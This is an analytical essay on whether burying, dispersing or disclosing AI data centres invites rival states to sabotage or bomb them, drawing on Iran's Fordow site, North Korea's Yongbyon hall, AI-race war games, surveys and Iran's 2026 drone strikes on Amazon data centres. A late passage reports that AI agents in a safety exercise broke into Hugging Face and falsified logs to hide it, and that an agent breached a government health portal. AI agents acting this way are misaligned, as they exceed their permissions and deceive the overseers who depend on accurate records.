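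An article from the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the zone of immunity moved the red line for an attack from a decision to build a bomb, which American intelligence had hoped to detect, to a "latent capability that might eventually lead to a weapon". Iran would be attacked at that stage because it might soon be able to protect the capability. A state that attacked an AI developer for burying an ordinary data centre would be moving the red line in the same way.

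Diplomacy then gave Iran's rivals another reason to wait. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and admitted inspectors. The mountain still protected the site, but Israel and the United States could see what was inside and had reason to expect warning of a change. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019, and by 2022 it was enriching there to 60%, close to weapons grade. The years without a strike are therefore not clear evidence that the mountain deterred an attack.

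In June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran. No Israeli weapon could reliably reach the halls at Fordow, so on 22 June American bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on the site. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that two American officers had studied Fordow since 2009, found that no existing weapon could destroy it, and helped to develop one. If his account is right, hardening gave Iran years of protection, but the United States used that time to prepare a heavier attack.

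The timing had less to do with Fordow. Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, and Iran's allies in the region were weak, so an attack was less risky than before. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA the day before the campaign began, but Israel cannot have prepared the campaign overnight, so the declaration did not cause it. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

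The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and caused the IAEA to lose sight of the programme. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, says his agency has seen no repair or reconstruction at the facilities damaged in 2025 and 2026. But he cannot say what has become of Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In March 2026 he said he believed much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

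Satellite evidence about other sites is less reassuring. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* cites CNN's finding of repair work at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel site near Natanz, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. At Parchin, Israel bombed the buried Taleghan 2 building in October 2024 and again in March 2026. Fabian, in *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear facility bombed*, reports that Iran has since capped the bomb holes with concrete, reinforced the site against blast and covered the work with a tarpaulin. Grossi may have meant only the nuclear facilities his agency normally inspects, which would explain why his account differs. Bombing does not seem to have led Iran to rebuild Fordow, but it led Iran to reinforce Taleghan 2 and make it harder to observe.

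The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time an official justification was that the chance to act was running out. In Business Today's *'We struck because…'*, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, says that Iran was digging bunkers that would make its missile and atomic programmes "immune within months", after which "no action could be taken". Iran's enemies described the bunkers and said they were unfinished; Iran had not announced an invulnerable site.

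There was little evidence for this claim. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that satellite images showed some clean-up at bombed sites and continued activity at sites that had not been attacked, but no sign that Iran had restarted its most sensitive nuclear work. Netanyahu and President Trump had also said in 2025 that they had destroyed the programme. Leaders can thus cite hardening as a reason for war even when outsiders see little for it to protect.

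American officials also applied the idea to Iran's ability to hit back. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran would not be allowed to "hide behind its ballistic missile programme" and that American forces would destroy its missiles, launchers, factories and navy, according to the National Herald's *US strikes aimed at ending Iran's missile threat*. He was still defending the war in those terms in September, Curtis (2026) reports in *Marco Rubio Says President Trump Prevented Iran From Reaching a 'Line of Immunity'*, on a conservative news site. If he was describing the decision accurately, missiles that Iran may have meant as a deterrent became targets in a much wider attack. But Rubio also gave other reasons, including that Washington had to act before an Israeli strike provoked retaliation against Americans, so it is unclear how much the fear of immunity contributed.

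### The hall with the blue roof

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, to their main nuclear complex at Yongbyon. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker describes looking down from a control room onto what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, where he had expected a few small groups. They told him construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit. The hall stood in a building he had inspected in 2008, when it was a disabled fuel plant, and foreign governments had apparently not noticed the change.

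The building stood above ground at a known site, under a bright blue roof, and was not hardened, so an American bomber could have destroyed it easily. Secrecy had protected it during construction. Any remaining protection came from North Korea's other forces and the possibility that it had similar plants elsewhere. This is therefore a case of a state disclosing a finished capability, with a hint of dispersal.

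Pyongyang chose a witness, Hecker, whom Washington would believe. The engineers told him they did not want to show him the centrifuge hall but their superiors had ordered it. They hurried his group through, reluctantly gave him the plant's capacity and refused to give the centrifuges' dimensions. This partial disclosure was a version of the middle course that Green and Long describe. Hecker calculated that the plant could make about two tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if North Korea rearranged it, up to 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. He could not confirm that it was running. When he said the world would worry about bombs, a senior official replied that people could think what they wanted.

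Hecker did not believe the construction dates. *What I Found in North Korea* (2010) argues that nobody could have obtained the materials and got so many centrifuges working together in that time. He thought North Korea had most likely run the machines for years at another site before moving them to Yongbyon, so he judged it "highly likely" that a covert plant able to make bomb fuel existed elsewhere. He thought the hall at Yongbyon was probably for reactor fuel, since North Korea would hardly have put a secret bomb plant where foreigners had already inspected and then invited them back. *Redefining denuclearization in North Korea* (2010) adds that the blue roof did not conceal the hall.

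Hecker's argument shows how disclosing one site can make a rival believe there are others. A plant that seems too advanced for its official history suggests an earlier plant, and a government that hid one building could hide a second. A state that unveiled a finished AI site with unexpectedly capable models might raise the same suspicion, whether or not it had any duplicates. Hecker also saw a limit on dispersal, because North Korea still had to import special steels, magnets and bearings. He therefore wanted governments to shut down its buying network rather than search for every hall. For AI, the equivalent would be controls on advanced chips, which could slow a dispersed programme without an attack on any site.

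On 13 November, a week before his report came out, Hecker sent a private summary, *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit* (2010), to Stephen Bosworth and Sung Kim, the American diplomats responsible for North Korea. He promised not to publish the news about enrichment until he had briefed the administration. After the report came out, Bosworth told reporters in Seoul that the plant was provocative but neither a surprise nor a crisis. South Korea's defence minister told parliament that his government could consider asking the United States to bring tactical nuclear weapons back to the peninsula, but his ministry soon played the idea down. On 23 November North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Hecker and his colleague Robert Carlin briefed Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, the same day, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies'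 *Hinge Points*. The shelling makes it hard to separate the allies' reaction to the centrifuges from their reaction to the attack.

Neither government publicly threatened to bomb the hall. Hecker called a military attack "out of the question" in his report, which resembles the reading that sabotage has become pointless. But he did not give the possible second plant as the reason, and there were stronger ones. He estimated that North Korea already had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs. Its artillery could reach Seoul, and China was its ally. In 1994, before North Korea had built the hall or tested a bomb, the Clinton administration considered attacking Yongbyon and held back largely because it expected a terrible war. Hecker thought the revelation of the hall did not fundamentally change the security calculus, because highly enriched uranium added little to what the plutonium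 already provided.

The contrast with Iran seems to support the idea that finished capability is safer to reveal than unfinished capability, but military differences explain it at least as well. Iran's rivals exposed Fordow during construction and talked of a last chance, while North Korea unveiled a completed hall and faced sanctions and diplomacy. Iran, unlike North Korea, had no nuclear weapons, Israel could fight it without endangering a neighbouring capital such as Seoul, and the United States later had a bomb that could reach the plant. Nobody knows how Washington would have treated an unfinished hall in North Korea.

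The disclosure helped Pyongyang in negotiations. Hecker thought that by unveiling a reactor project and the enrichment plant to fuel it, North Korea had redefined what giving up its nuclear programme would mean, because it could now claim a civilian reason to keep the centrifuges. In February 2012 it agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon and readmit inspectors there, while the United States prepared to send food aid. The deal collapsed after a North Korean rocket launch that April. Even if it had held, inspectors would have monitored enrichment only at Yongbyon, where North Korea had chosen to show its plant. In 2018 outside researchers identified a suspected second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

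## Evidence from war games, simulations and surveys

In principle, a war game can run the same crisis twice, once with a finished centrifuge hall like North Korea's and once with a half-built one. Several groups have built games about an AI race, and players sometimes attack a rival's projects. Judging by the organisers' descriptions, none of these games was designed to isolate the effect of hardening, dispersal or disclosure. They give indirect evidence about the three readings, mostly from what players do when they think they are running out of time.

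### Games about stopping a rival

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, the most directly relevant game. The game explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI progress, and which conditions make the competition more or less stable. It also examines how beliefs about the pace of AI affect players' strategy and tolerance for risk. RAND offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. If players in a few early games attack after a certain kind of news, that news is a possible trigger to test, but the strength of its effect is still unknown.

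How soon players expect a rival to reach AGI could matter more than what they believe about its underground facilities. Suppose a player expects a rival to reach AGI in one year and learns that the rival's underground site will open in three. The site will open too late to protect the project, so the announcement should hardly affect when the player attempts sabotage. If the player instead expects AGI in ten years, the site will end the opportunity for sabotage long before the AI is dangerous. A game that tested hardening without recording when its players expected AGI could therefore produce results that looked contradictory.

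RAND's exercises with American policymakers support the same conclusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants recommended an American response to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. These participants would presumably also be the most alarmed by a closing window for sabotage. Bypassing the usual procedures would remove some of the checks that might catch a mistake, such as an attack on a harmless project.

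Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop game, usually has four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also found that companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. A government that has learned to distrust such assurances is unlikely to accept a company's claim that it is hardening a facility only to prevent theft.

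The developers drew on what facilitators remembered from 43 games, a large number for this field. But facilitators also explain the rules and judge which moves succeed, and they may remember the dramatic games best. The developers say "sometimes" without giving a rate, and a team can fall behind in many ways. The finding supports the claim that fear of losing the race can lead to violence, but it doesn't show whether a leader that protected its sites would have suffered more attacks or fewer.

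### When sabotage becomes routine

David Abecassis reports in an essay for MIRI that the American and Chinese sides in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both kept working, more slowly, and the arrangement was stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited. The formal model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies* also predicts mutual sabotage, but in that model repeated play and the chance of a preemptive strike make the rivalry less stable.

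Steady mutual sabotage would change how a rival sees hardening. In an invented example, the leader needs 12 more months of undisturbed work to reach superintelligence and the other side needs 18. If sabotage slows each side by 30%, they need about 17 and 26 months, and the leader's advantage grows from six months to almost nine. If only the leader fully protects its project, it finishes in 12 months and its advantage grows to nearly 14. If only the lagging side fully protects its project, it finishes less than a month behind.

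In a contest like this, no single month is a rival's last chance to attack. Protection speeds up one side, but its rival can respond by protecting its own project, increasing its sabotage or spending more on research. A sudden attack is therefore less likely than the closing-window reading implies, unless the change in speed decides the race. A lagging state also seems to have a strong reason to harden, although most of the debate is about a leading United States and sabotage by China.

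The designers of a war game usually decide how much sabotage slows a project, through a fixed rule, a roll of dice or a facilitator's judgement. If the rules always let developers restore a saved copy of a model, players will learn that sabotage only delays a project, and this result partly repeats the designers' assumption. The game might go very differently if its designer shared Delaney's view that malicious code could leave a country unable to trust its own models. Designers could run the same scenario under both assumptions and report how much the players' choices depended on them.

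### Attacks seen from the defender's side

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which American players, including former federal officials, faced a hostile state that was already attacking. In the scenario, China first runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the crisis escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign interference, hacking and physical attack quickly enough to respond.

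That confusion weakens any threat to retaliate for damaged data centres, and Mazarr's plan relies partly on such threats. Companies have another ordinary reason to harden, since a company that suffers arson would want fences and guards whether the culprits were local protesters or foreign agents.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players acted as a committee of the US president's senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. After four runs of the exercise, they recommended more resilience. That is sensible advice for dealing with rogue software, but the players represented American officials, and a game would need a team playing the rival to show how Beijing would interpret that resilience.

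In *Red Kraken*, a cyber game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, the attacker responds to how the defender protects its targets. In the scenario, China wants to move against Taiwan and delay American forces on their way there. Each side spreads a limited supply of tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI systems that help to run them, and wins a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent. The American team spread its defences across old and new kinds of target, and the attackers then concentrated on West Coast ports.

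Under the game's token rule, if each side had 20 tokens and the defender put two on every target, the attacker would need five to win one target and could win four. If the defender added six tokens to the ports, the attacker would need 11 to win there and would probably choose another target. The game covers attacks on transport in wartime, so it is weak evidence about whether China would attack an AI project in peacetime, but it does support Mueller's warning about partial defences.

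### Surveys about striking nuclear sites

Survey experiments, unlike most war games, give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. In 2010 the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used them to study support for preventive strikes on nuclear facilities. They asked 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Support for a strike was about 13 percentage points lower among the British and about 11 points lower among the Americans when the country was described as a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and had more moral objections to bombing one.

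All respondents had the same six-month deadline, so the study cannot show how having less time to act affects support. It suggests that people's opinion of the owner affects how they respond to a dangerous capability. Americans might worry less about a bunker in Britain than about an identical one in China, and Chinese respondents might see American bunkers the way Americans see Chinese ones.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino came closer to testing the effect of protection. They asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and varied the chance that conventional missiles would succeed. When conventional and nuclear missiles both had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred nuclear weapons. When the chance for conventional missiles fell to 45%, about half did. This suggests that if hardening a site made conventional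 weapons less effective, some people would favor a more destructive weapon, which is consistent with the wider-attack reading.

However, the terrorists in that survey could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the scenario made the danger clear. China and the United States could retaliate that way, and a data centre in either country might be training an ordinary commercial model. The survey also told respondents the odds, whereas officials would have to estimate them from satellite pictures and disputed intelligence. It is good evidence that many people will accept a harsher attack for a better chance of success, but weak evidence that governments would do so against a nuclear power.

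Public opinion is also an imperfect guide to cabinet decisions, because ministers receive secret intelligence, argue with generals and have to answer for the consequences. A survey can estimate how many voters share a belief like Barak's that the last chance to attack is passing, but it cannot show whether colleagues would stop a minister who held that belief, as Barak's did.

Role-players argue with colleagues too, but they don't suffer the consequences of a mistake, so they may attack more readily than ministers would. They may also be more careful than real leaders, because they know that experts are judging them. Players also know that the game will end at a set time and that they won't have to live with the aftermath, which makes a final attack more tempting for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

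### An experiment on disclosure

Small samples are an equally serious problem. Suppose a team ran six games, three with finished tunnels and three with unfinished ones, and the players attacked only in the three with unfinished tunnels. If the tunnels made no difference and three of the six groups were going to attack anyway, chance would produce this split one time in 20. A less clear-cut split would be almost no evidence of an effect. Tests of how people respond to disclosure need many more participants and a design that changes one thing at a time.

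Participants in such an experiment would advise a government whose rival leads in AI. The rival announces that it is protecting its main AI project, and the researchers randomly vary three details:

- The protection is already finished, or the rival will finish it in 18 months.
- The rival invites inspectors, or it keeps the site secret.
- The adviser's own country has the same protection, or it has none.

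Combining these details gives eight versions of the story. One comparison group would read about the same project with no protection. Another would read about unfinished, secret, one-sided protection discovered by their own side's spies, not announced by the rival. Comparing this second group with the one that reads about the same protection announced by the rival would show whether disclosure matters apart from the hardening itself.

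The scenario should leave the project's purpose unclear. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so a real government could rarely classify a project clearly as one or the other. Participants would estimate the chance that the project is a bid for dominance, and the chance that an attack would stop it now or in two years. Then they would choose whether to wait, negotiate, sabotage the project quietly, attack only the main site, or attack every known site and its power supply. Their answers would distinguish between the readings.

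| Reading | Estimated chance of stopping the project | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is now pointless | Low now and later | Wait or negotiate |
| The last chance is passing | High now, low later | Attack the main site soon |
| Any attack must be wider | Low for the main site alone, higher for a wide attack | Attack many sites, now or later |

If the briefing states the odds, as it did in the terrorist laboratory survey, the experiment shows how people respond to them. Asking participants to estimate the odds themselves would instead show how disclosure changes their beliefs, which is closer to the question a real government faces. Researchers could give each kind of briefing to half the participants, but they would need a larger sample.

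With about 700 participants across the eight versions, the survey would have a four in five chance of detecting a change in any one detail that raised support for attack from 30% to 40%. Testing whether inspections reduce support for attack by 10 points more when the tunnels are unfinished would take about 2,800 participants. Those sizes are ordinary for an online survey of the public, but researchers are very unlikely to recruit that many senior officials, so a second stage would use team games and aim to detect only large effects. With 30 games for each of two versions, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 30% to 65% in the share of games with an attack, but probably not a rise from 30% to 40%.

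Sixty games is a lot but feasible, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of simulations. It would be harder to find Chinese participants with government experience, who are needed because games in which Americans play Beijing show only what Americans believe about it.

The briefing would also have to specify when participants should expect AGI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a two-stage game-theoretic model, in which each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry and then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. An experiment set six months before AGI might therefore find that inspections hardly matter, while one set five years earlier might find that they matter a great deal. A follow-up study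 could usefully vary the date.

AI models could play thousands of games at little cost, but it would be risky to treat their choices as forecasts of human ones. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They criticise such research for its small numbers of runs, uncontrolled variables and lack of baselines, and conclude that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. For the experiment on disclosure, AI players would be most useful before any people took part, for testing whether a small change of wording in the briefing altered the choices more than the tunnels did.

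## What states and companies have done since data centres became targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones attacked and damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, so the strikes are better evidence of how data centres fail and how their owners react than of whether a rival would attack to prevent superintelligence.

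### The strikes on Amazon

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of buildings with separate power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region on the same day. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports about 60 disrupted services, and Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026) describes outages at banks, payment services and consumer apps.

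Water from fire-suppression systems added to the damage from the explosions by soaking some of the equipment, according to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institution. In the UAE a fire led the authorities to cut the power to a whole cluster of data centres, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Hendrycks had called missile strikes on data centres needless because cutting the power would be enough, but here the authorities cut it themselves after the attacker had used explosives.

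AWS took more than a day to name drones as the cause. On the Sunday it said that "objects" had hit a building and started a fire. It first blamed drones on Monday afternoon, Pacific time, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The delay mattered little in a war already under way. If an American training site caught fire during a peacetime crisis with China, officials might spend that time deciding whether they were under attack.

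Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of its armed forces, claimed responsibility for the strikes. Brookings reports that, according to Iranian state media, the Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iranian sources told local media that the strikes were part of a wider campaign against US-linked technology. AWS, however, said the Bahrain damage came from a drone that landed close to the building. The Guards may have aimed at the site and missed, or they may have claimed a near miss as a success.

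In July the Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at the Bahrain site and completely destroyed it. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that Iranian media called this retaliation for an American attack on Darkhovin, a nuclear power station under construction, and that Bahrain had not yet responded. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) also reports the destruction as a claim.

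AWS itself gave better evidence of lasting damage in mid-September, when it said that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). In *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), Iran's state broadcaster Press TV presented the news as a success for Iran's retaliation. AWS's statement confirms serious damage in Bahrain, but it does not show how much of it dates from March and how much, if any, from July.

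Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre. In the Gulf, repairs were not finished after six and a half months, which is longer than the six-month delay Delaney used to decide whether sabotage had worked. Repairs would presumably go faster in a country at peace, but they might go slower at a site full of the newest AI chips, which are harder to replace than ordinary servers.

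### Moving the work elsewhere

Amazon responded mainly by moving work out of the war zone. AWS urged customers to shift critical operations to other regions, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. It expected a long recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported, and told customers that the region remained unpredictable. By September many customers were running their systems elsewhere.

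This dispersal worked well for the customers, but the dispersal AWS had built in beforehand worked badly. Availability zones protect against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones independently had a one in 100 chance of a serious fire in a given year, two of them would burn in the same year less than once in 3,000 years. An attacker with enough drones can hit two on the same morning. Experts cited by Daily Pakistan made a similar point about repeated attacks on sites packed into a small area. A company can therefore have plenty of redundancy by industry standards but very little resilience against an armed force, and a rival that sees three sites on a map would be wrong to assume that the owner has prepared for war.

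A training run for an advanced AI model would be harder to move than a bank's payment system. A bank needs a modest number of ordinary servers, which a cloud company can usually find in another region. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips with fast connections between them. To continue after losing its main site, a developer would need a second site of similar size standing partly idle. Keeping that much spare capacity is so expensive that a rival might reasonably ask what it was for.

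The UAE had bought advanced American interceptors before the war, but drones still reached two Amazon data centres. Small states and armed groups can also attack with cheap drones, so air-defence batteries around data centres would now have an obvious purpose unrelated to rivalry between superpowers.

Events in the Gulf provide little evidence of whether a rival would treat such measures as escalation. When the Guards claimed the July strike, the reported reason was the attack on Darkhovin, with no mention of Amazon's efforts to move its customers elsewhere. Iran was already at war and was choosing among targets it could reach, so it had no need to consider whether Amazon's precautions would soon leave it unable to stop an AI project.

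### Large sites and mixed motives

AI developers do much of their training at a few very large sites. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of a million American homes. Data centres on that scale need power lines, substations and cooling plants that are visible in satellite images. The Brookings analysis describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and the Gulf strikes are evidence of that vulnerability.

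In an interview reported in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*, Rathje, a former Pentagon official, argued that one strike could cripple a government or weapons system that relied on a single centralised data centre. That is true of some systems, but the customers who moved their work out of the Gulf show that dependence on a particular data centre can be temporary.

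Concentration is even greater further up the supply chain. Superpowers may have many data centres, but Taiwanese companies make and package most of the advanced chips inside them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing supply chains could contain Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage, and that moving production to the United States would take years. If the warning is right, a rival could still have access through the equipment to a site protected by rock and air defences. Replacing the suspect parts would be ordinary good practice, but it would also close one covert route for sabotage. China could track the new factories for years before they opened.

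Some protected or remote sites were chosen at least partly for reasons unrelated to sabotage. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Both have guards because of their nuclear work, but the department chose them largely for their land, their power connections and the chance of quicker permits. Some years before the present race for AGI, Tencent put a data centre inside hills in Guizhou province in China, where the cool climate reduces the cost of cooling servers. The rock would also help protect it from bombs, and an American analyst could not tell from a satellite picture of the tunnel entrances which reason had mattered more.

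Government help in protecting an AI company from theft can make its work look more like a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND study which found that a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights without such help. The paper also notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China called for the country to try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project. If American security agencies took over the defence of one company's network because Chinese hackers had been stealing its work, officials in Beijing who remembered the commission's advice could see this as the beginning of that programme.

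Data centres also face opposition at home. AlterNet cites reporting by *WIRED* on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished American security reports, in which the Department of Homeland Security identifies anti-technology activists as an emerging threat. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans are rebelling against the building of data centres and the power plants that supply them. A company facing this opposition might build somewhere remote and put up a high fence. The site would then look very much like the ones Hendrycks wanted, far from any city, or like one whose owner was preparing to withstand an attack. Owners in dangerous regions have another motive for such precautions, since ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage and leave them to bear much of the loss.

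Developers gained another reason to tighten security in mid-2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions both incidents. OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August 2026. To contain its agents, a developer has to control and monitor every outside connection and limit who can use the most capable models. Foreign spies depend on the same connections and staff accounts, so these measures also help keep spies out.

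A foreign intelligence service would see only that it had lost access. It could read about the Hugging Face break-in, which makes an innocent explanation more likely, but a developer planning a bid for dominance would have made the same changes in the same month. Because so many owners have innocent reasons to harden their facilities, hardening should only slightly change a rival's estimate of the chance of such a bid, as in the earlier calculation with ordinary projects. This applies to fences, guards and network controls, but less to deep burial, which few owners choose and which a wave of arson or hacking would not explain.

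Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an American air-power institute, called data a "strategic asset" in an opinion article reported by Fortune in May. He argued that data infrastructure would connect the Pentagon's long-range weapons, aircraft, satellites and missile defences. Iran described the Bahrain site in nearly the same way to justify attacking it. A government that agrees with Deptula will guard data centres because its armed forces need them, as it would guard an air base. Unlike an air base, however, a data centre could run logistics software one month and train a dangerous model the next, without any need to change how it is guarded.

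### An American case for planning sabotage

In most arguments about MAIM, China is the possible saboteur of an American project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses possible American sabotage of a Chinese project. The paper, by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, covers how competition between the two countries would change if AGI were imminent or already existed.

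Stokes's passages on attack start with milder methods, including sabotage of the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The last option is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. He notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", as quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. The order resembles the escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues.

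CNAS formally recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, a more modest proposal than the call to bomb China that TechRadar's headline suggested. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening channels with Beijing, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. According to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on an overseas Chinese news site, Stokes said at an event about the report that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

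Stokes is less alarmed about AGI than the people who proposed MAIM. He argues that the first state to build it would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. That view makes an early attack harder to justify, since a rival that has AGI but has not yet gained much from it can still be bargained with or copied. If the gains come slowly, his recommendation to prepare to steal the technology makes more sense than bombing. Theft would depend on weak Chinese network security, and according to the article on 华侨网, he admits that for decades American agencies have not been organised to steal technology.

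He also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A government that wanted to attack before China had AGI would then have no clear date to work from. The opening of an underground site is much easier to see, because digging and power lines show progress from month to month. Planners might therefore time an attack by the construction work instead of by the arrival of AGI.

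Conventional bombs are enough only while the important sites are exposed. A Chinese official who took that seriously would have good reason to bury the next data centre or spread its work over several sites. American planners might then hold that step against China, even though their own published discussion had encouraged it. An open exercise on intervention therefore has a drawback that the report's other recommendations, such as better channels with Beijing, would partly offset.

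### How Chinese commentators answered

Chinese newspapers and websites responded within about a week. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), calls a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centres "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. The article objects that Stokes treated a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

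*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in *Global Times*, which is published by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism. It stressed that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and said that China would not let the idea succeed. It also said that if this kind of thinking spread, a country might label supercomputers, chip plants, power grids and communications hubs strategic threats. The article was responding to a report mainly about data centres, but its list roughly matches the targets of a wider attack, so people who feel threatened with a narrow strike may assume that a wide one would follow.

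Commentators disagreed about how official the threat was. Global Times emphasised that Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank, later held a senior White House post, and suggested that extreme ideas could pass into policy by the same route. The article on 华侨网 noted that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but said that open discussion of strikes would poison the atmosphere. American analysts face the same difficulty when a Chinese company builds in a tunnel, because they must judge how far the company acts for the state.

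Global Times said that the report raised the possibility of a "preemptive strike", while 华侨网 used the Chinese term for a preventive strike, which is more accurate for an attack on China before it had developed AGI. Neither publication called for Chinese data centres to be buried or defended. Global Times instead called for more open international cooperation on AI. But such commentary serves partly to influence foreign opinion, and it does not show what the armed forces or the security ministries concluded.

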